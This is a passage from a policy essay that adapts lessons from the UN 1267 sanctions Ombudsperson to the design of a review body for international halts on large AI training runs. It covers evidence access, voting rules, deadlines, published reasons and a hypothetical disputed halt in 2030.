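Under Lang's condition, an Ombudsperson could review only some of the decisions made under the MIRI plan. A ban on all training above 10²⁴ FLOP applies to everyone, so it involves no individual decision to review, although a company might still dispute that its run exceeded the threshold. An order to pause one company's run is an individual decision, and so is a refusal to grant one of the exemptions that Scher and colleagues would allow for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the head of the Technical Body considers safe.

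The office has never covered sanctions on weapons programmes, which are the sanctions most like an AI halt. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, researchers at the UN University proposed in 2018 that each kind of sanctions regime have a review suited to its purpose. American diplomats told Lang that an independent review for a North Korean general responsible for ballistic missiles would be politically impossible. Governments might feel the same about a reviewer who could lift a halt on a rival's AI project.

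### What each kind of mistake costs

The permanent members could accept an Ombudsperson who often recommended release, partly because a mistaken release was seldom final. Lang points out that the United States can keep a delisted person on its own list, which has effects far beyond its borders. The Committee can also relist people. It relisted one man shortly after removing him, with the Ombudsperson's agreement, because information had emerged that she had not had during her review. Delay hurt the petitioner far more than it hurt the states, and Lang reported no known case of a delisted person returning to terrorism.

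A wrong decision about AI has different consequences from one about sanctions. If the body keeps a harmless run halted, the developer loses money and perhaps its lead, and the public waits longer for any benefits from the model. If the body lifts the halt on a dangerous run, the harm could reach people everywhere, and copies of the finished model may be impossible to recover.

Suppose a halted run has probability *p* of being dangerous, wrongly releasing it would do harm *H*, and wrongly keeping a harmless run stopped would cost *C*. Keeping the halt is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). If a mistaken halt costs $1 billion and a mistaken release costs $9 billion, the halt should continue whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If a mistaken release costs $999 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. Two reviewers could therefore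 agree on every fact in a case and still make opposite recommendations, if one fears an expensive cyberattack and the other fears human extinction.

Under the most pessimistic estimates, the formula would justify a halt based on a rumour. But *C* is larger than the company's losses, because a state whose companies suffer repeated false alarms may leave the treaty, which would raise the danger for everyone. A mistaken halt could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a company could lose its whole lead during a fourteen-month review if its rivals kept working.

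An AI halt body could reduce *H* by releasing runs in stages. Unlike a name, which is either on the List or off it, a training run can resume for a week with inspectors present and then stop again for tests. The Technical Body could already demand saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints, during monitored runs. With staged release, a reviewer who was fairly sure that a run was safe could recommend letting it resume, with less at stake if they were wrong.

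### An independent reviewer, with engineers

The Ombudsperson had little formal independence, and Lang credits much of the office's success to the people who held it. The first four had all been judges. The United States had wanted someone from a counter-terrorism agency, but European governments insisted on a judicial background. That background suited the work, because the office had to decide whether someone was associated with Al-Qaida or ISIL, which Lang calls a simple, factual question, and a judge used to weighing testimony can answer it with two staff.

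A judge could not decide alone whether a half-trained model might help someone break into a power grid. An AI halt body would need a panel chaired by a judge, with members or staff who can test models, read training logs and tell what a chip is doing from its activity. Most people with those skills work for developers or for governments that want their own developers to succeed. The body would therefore need strict rules on shareholdings and future jobs, and salaries high enough to recruit from industry.

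When reformers discussed a panel for the List in 2009, the objection was that a state would have to trust every member with its intelligence. An AI halt body could avoid this problem by having only the chair read the intelligence while engineers examine the model and the data centre. The chair could then ask the engineers to check the electricity records for a particular week without telling them why.

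The reviewer would also face stronger pressure than the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson's contracts, some as short as one month, were never suitable for someone who had to disappoint powerful governments, and they would be even less suitable for someone who also had to disappoint one of the world's richest companies. A single long term, a budget fixed several years ahead and a deputy would be worth adding. The Ombudsperson had no deputy to take over when the post was empty from August 2017 to July 2018, and one petitioner whose case was pending waited almost two years for a decision.

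Lang argues that states should create even weak reviewers, because a skilful office-holder can strengthen the institution over time. The Ombudsperson's history supports this, but the improvements came slowly. Reverse consensus took eighteen months and redacted reports took about eleven years. An AI halt body might have to decide its most important case in its first year, so its founders would need to put these protections in the treaty. Some governments would then refuse to sign. If the choice were between a weak reviewer and none, Lang's argument would still support creating the weak one, though the body could not count on having time to improve it.

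### Access to the evidence and to the model

Kimberly Prost could not order states to show her their files, but reverse consensus made it risky for them to withhold information. According to Lang, she also made clear early on that she would not consider an allegation unless a state gave her the information behind it, which surprised governments that had expected their word to be enough.

The same pressure would work on a state that accused a foreign company of secret training, because the halt would end if the state showed the reviewer no evidence. But the pressure depends on the accuser holding the evidence, and in an AI case the developer and its host state would hold most of it. If missing evidence always counted in favour of release, they would gain by hiding the logs. The rule would have to count missing evidence against whoever withheld it, so a developer that hid its logs would stay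 under the halt for longer.

The Ombudsperson relies on states to share evidence voluntarily, so an AI halt body should require developers to give its reviewer access. Scher and colleagues would already require developers to show the Technical Body their code and data for monitored runs, and the reviewer would need the same access for any run the body had stopped.

Storing copies of powerful models would make the reviewer's office a target for thieves. The engineers could instead test each model where it is, on machines with no internet connection, and leave without taking any data. A dishonest developer might then show them a less dangerous version, so the halt order should require developers to preserve every checkpoint and log from the moment it takes effect. Banks routinely keep records of old transfers, but a developer can delete a training log in minutes. The order would also have to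 leave some chips running for these tests.

*The Security Council's 1267/1989 Targeted Sanctions Regime* (2015), a law article, argues that the Council's top-down structure will probably never give reviewers enough access to confidential material, and instead proposes decentralising how people are designated for sanctions. Applied to AI, this would let a national authority order the halt and a national court review it. This might work well when a government stops one of its own companies, since its courts can see the government's files. It would work badly for accusations between states, because the accuser would be unlikely to send its intelligence to a court in the country it was accusing.

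### What the developer should hear

A lawyer who had represented petitioners told Lang that the "dialogue" with the Ombudsperson had been an eight-hour interrogation based on material that had not been disclosed to the defence. The arrangement was tolerable partly because most petitioners won anyway, and partly because the questions were about the petitioner's own life, which he knew better than anyone.

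A developer also knows its own work best, and it could answer an allegation quickly if the body told it the data centre, the dates and the rough amount of computing power alleged. These details seem a reasonable minimum to disclose in every case. They would reveal less about a source than the evidence would, but a company that learned the exact starting date of the alleged run could work out who had known it, so the chair might sometimes have to give only the month.

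The body should tell the developer about the halt at the moment it begins. A day's warning would help an innocent company prepare its answer, but it would also give a guilty one time to send the model abroad.

The developer would still be unable to examine some findings, such as a test showing that its model had entered a government's classified network. In these cases, the AI halt body could appoint a security-cleared lawyer to contest the secret evidence for the developer. The Ombudsperson's procedure has no such lawyer. A wealthy company could also pay for cleared engineers to help the lawyer.

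The developer should also be able to apply for review directly, without needing its government's support. Biersteker and van den Herik count direct access to an independent reviewer as a basic element of fair procedure. Large companies would normally have their government's support, but a government might abandon a small developer in exchange for a trade concession.

### A test that also covers the past

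Prost had to invent the standard she applied to the List, and Lang cites her admission that she "made it up". Every later Ombudsperson kept it. An AI halt body should also have a written standard, but the founding states should agree on it themselves. If a reviewer invented one while considering an American company's case, one side or the other would immediately accuse the reviewer of bias.

The standard of "a reasonable and credible basis" would work for factual disputes, such as whether a run had passed the compute limit, but it fits predictions less well. Scher and colleagues say they chose compute limits because nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. If the ground for a halt is a dangerous ability, the treaty should name the tests that count and the probability of serious harm that would justify stopping a run. Setting that probability is a political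 judgment, like the one in the arithmetic above, and governments should take responsibility for it.

An AI halt body should not copy the Ombudsperson's exclusive focus on the present. That focus makes sense for people, who can leave Al-Qaida. But an illegally trained model keeps its abilities after training stops, so a reviewer who asked only whether a company was training illegally today would have to ignore a model it had trained illegally last year.

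The focus on the present also protected governments that had proposed names on poor evidence. Lang thinks the Council would never have accepted the office otherwise, and he may well be right. In AI, though, an accuser may have a commercial motive, since a false accusation could stop a rival's work for months. Such accusations would be riskier to make if the reviewer could also decide whether the original accusation had a proper basis. That ruling could come a year later and support a claim for compensation, which the sanctions procedure never offered.

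### Who can overrule the reviewer

Reverse consensus did more than any other feature to make the Ombudsperson effective, but copying it unchanged would be a serious mistake for an AI halt body.

The rule's hardest test was the case of Saad al-Faqih, a Saudi dissident and former professor of medicine. After Prost recommended removing him from the List, Saudi Arabia called the British prime minister and the German foreign minister, among others, to keep him on it. Lang's interviews show that twelve of the Committee's fifteen members, including all five permanent ones, voted to overrule her. Many did so to avoid offending an ally, whatever they thought of the evidence. Germany, South Africa and Guatemala refused. The Saudi ambassador threatened to break off relations with Guatemala, but its ambassador pointed out that the two countries had no relations. Al-Faqih came off the List in 2012.

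Any of the twelve could still have sent the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member could have vetoed Kadi's removal from the sanctions list. American officials talked them out of it because they thought a referral would wreck the procedure while his second case was still before the European courts. Lang adds that if Saudi Arabia had been a permanent member, it would surely have used its veto.

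The rule worked because the members who held out had no stake in al-Faqih's case and cared about the procedure. The American and Chinese governments on the MIRI draft's Executive Council would have as much at stake in almost every case as Saudi Arabia had in al-Faqih's. If they had to agree before they could block a release, either could free its own company's run by voting to release it. An ordinary veto would be no better, because the accusing state could use it to keep a rival's run stopped forever.

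A larger body could exclude both the accusing state and the host state from the vote, which would leave thirteen voters in a body of fifteen. Lang suggests that voting rules between consensus and reverse consensus, such as qualified majorities, deserve more attention. Wrongly releasing a run and wrongly keeping one stopped do unequal harm, which is a reason to use two such rules. Seven votes might be enough to block a release that the reviewer had recommended, while nine would be needed to release a run that the reviewer wanted to keep stopped.

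But under that rule, the twelve governments that gave way to Saudi Arabia would have won. Making it easier to block a dangerous release also makes it easier for governments to block a safe one as a favour to an ally. Requiring each member that votes against the reviewer to publish its reasons would discourage this, but not prevent it.

The losing side might also get around the decision. Lang found that when Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale, the founder of Al Barakaat, came off the List, the Council's members immediately put him on the Somalia and Eritrea list, which has no Ombudsperson, for the same alleged conduct. American diplomats called this "our clever little way of getting around a very tricky problem". They also said he had belonged on the Somalia list all along. A state that failed to keep an AI run halted could similarly cut off the company's chips, or claim a right to sabotage the hardware.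 A treaty could at least forbid members from seeking another halt of the same run without new evidence.

### Deadlines in days, and the right time for review

Lang calculates that, up to September 2022, the Committee took an average of 10.6 months to decide a petition, including 7.4 months for the Ombudsperson's part. Recent cases have taken longer. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, Lionel Dumont petitioned on 28 December 2023 and was removed from the sanctions list on 21 February 2025, almost fourteen months later. Delays of this length rarely changed the facts about a petitioner.

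If an AI halt body had to hold a hearing before every halt, a secret training run could finish in the meantime. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate, a thousand chips would need about twelve days. For undeclared training, the review therefore has to come after the halt.

When a company declares a training run and seeks approval for it, the review can take place before the run starts, and a month of argument puts nobody in danger. The body could also settle general disputes in advance, such as how to count the computation in a run that several companies share, so that companies know the answer before they spend any money.

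The review after an emergency halt could have three parts. Within about three days, the reviewer would decide whether the inspectors had found anything to support the accusation. A full report would follow within a month, while the model and the evidence were still recent. The question of whether the accuser had behaved properly could wait a year, because nobody's safety would depend on the answer.

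Every deadline would also need a consequence for missing it, because the Committee has sometimes taken months to consider the Ombudsperson's finished reports. The halt could lapse if the accuser or the body missed a deadline, and continue if the developer or its host had caused the delay, so that a guilty company could not end the halt by stalling.

### Reasons that outsiders can read

Prost told Lang that the lack of transparency was the process's biggest weakness, and that she would have preferred to publish redacted versions of her opinions. The petitioner eventually gained a right to a redacted copy, but other listed people still cannot learn from his case. This secrecy would be a poor model for an AI halt body, because developers need to know which conduct leads to a halt, and governments that are not party to a case need some way to tell whether the body treats American and Chinese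 companies alike.

One reason for secrecy would be weaker for an AI halt body. The Ombudsperson hides the names of people whose petitions fail, partly to spare them further harm, but customers and investors would probably soon notice that a large developer had stopped training. An unexplained halt would encourage speculation about what the model had done.

An AI halt body should give written reasons, as the Ombudsperson does, but publish them for halts it upholds as well as those it lifts. Test results and training methods would still need protection, so the body could give its members and the developer a detailed decision, with different passages removed for each, and publish a short version within days. The short version should state the rule at issue, the kind of evidence that supported the accusation and whether the reviewer found the developer's answer convincing.

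### A disputed halt in March 2030

Suppose fifteen states run an AI halt body under a treaty with the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. On 4 March 2030, one member accuses a company in another member state of using 2,000 chips in a declared data centre to train a banned model since 20 February. If the chips are comparable to H100s, they would have passed the limit in about six days. The accusing state has an informant, an engineer at the company. It also knows that the building uses as much electricity at night, when its customers are asleep, as in the daytime. The host state replies that the chips only answer queries from customers abroad, using an older model that the treaty permits.

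Under the Committee's original rules, the case would end there, because the host state would object. The Ombudsperson's procedure could apply only if the host state were outside the body or gave way. The middle column of the table shows what would happen if the host state gave way, the office accepted the company's petition on 1 April, and each stage then took as long as it did in Yassine Chekkouri's case. The right-hand column applies the changes suggested above.

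| Stage | Ombudsperson's procedure | Adapted procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Halt begins | 6 March 2030 | 5 March 2030, after the chair reads the file |
| Inspectors and engineers enter | No provision | 6 March 2030 |
| First ruling on the evidence | None | 8 March 2030 |
| Company answers the case | From 1 October 2030 | By 19 March 2030 |
| Reviewer's report | 1 February 2031 | 5 April 2030 |
| Decision | 3 June 2031 | 15 April 2030 |
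| Ruling on the original accusation | None | By 5 March 2031 |

If a halt body copied the Ombudsperson's procedure, an innocent company's chips would sit idle for almost fifteen months. By then its customers would have gone elsewhere, and the decision would not include a finding that the accusation was false.

If the company is guilty and has had the banned model on its drives all along, the same procedure may release it. The accusing state wants to protect its engineer, so it sends the reviewer only an opinion. The reviewer gives the opinion little weight, finds no sign of illegal training since the chips stopped in March 2030, and recommends release. One friendly government can then stop the others from overruling the recommendation.

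Under the adapted procedure, the accusing state shows its file only to the chair. The chair sends the engineers to compare the data centre's logs with its electricity use and with the programs on the chips. If the engineers find only customers' queries, the halt ends on 8 March and the company has lost three days. If they find a training run, the chips stay off, and the engineers spend the next four weeks testing what the company has built.

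This version can also fail, because the host state might refuse to let anyone in. The state could not easily claim to be protecting secrets on other computers, since Scher and colleagues propose that states keep AI chips apart from unrelated hardware. But the body would have no force of its own, so it would have to rely again on persuasion, sanctions or, under the MIRI draft, an attack on the building.

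A quick halt could also expose the engineer. If a halt comes the day after someone reports the run, the company will look closely at everyone who knew about it. The accusing state could wait and hide its visit among routine inspections, but in the meantime 2,000 chips would complete another 10²⁴ FLOP every six days.

A month might be too short to judge whether the model is dangerous. The engineers could establish that the company broke the limit and still disagree about the danger. The body would then have to decide whether the company must delete the model, a more drastic order than any the Ombudsperson has reviewed.

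The worst failure would be a false clearance. A company that expected inspectors might prepare convincing logs and switch its chips to answering customers' queries before they arrived. The reviewer would lift the halt on 8 March, and the rule against repeated accusations would then protect the company until someone produced new evidence, which could be hard if the engineer who supplied the first evidence no longer worked there.
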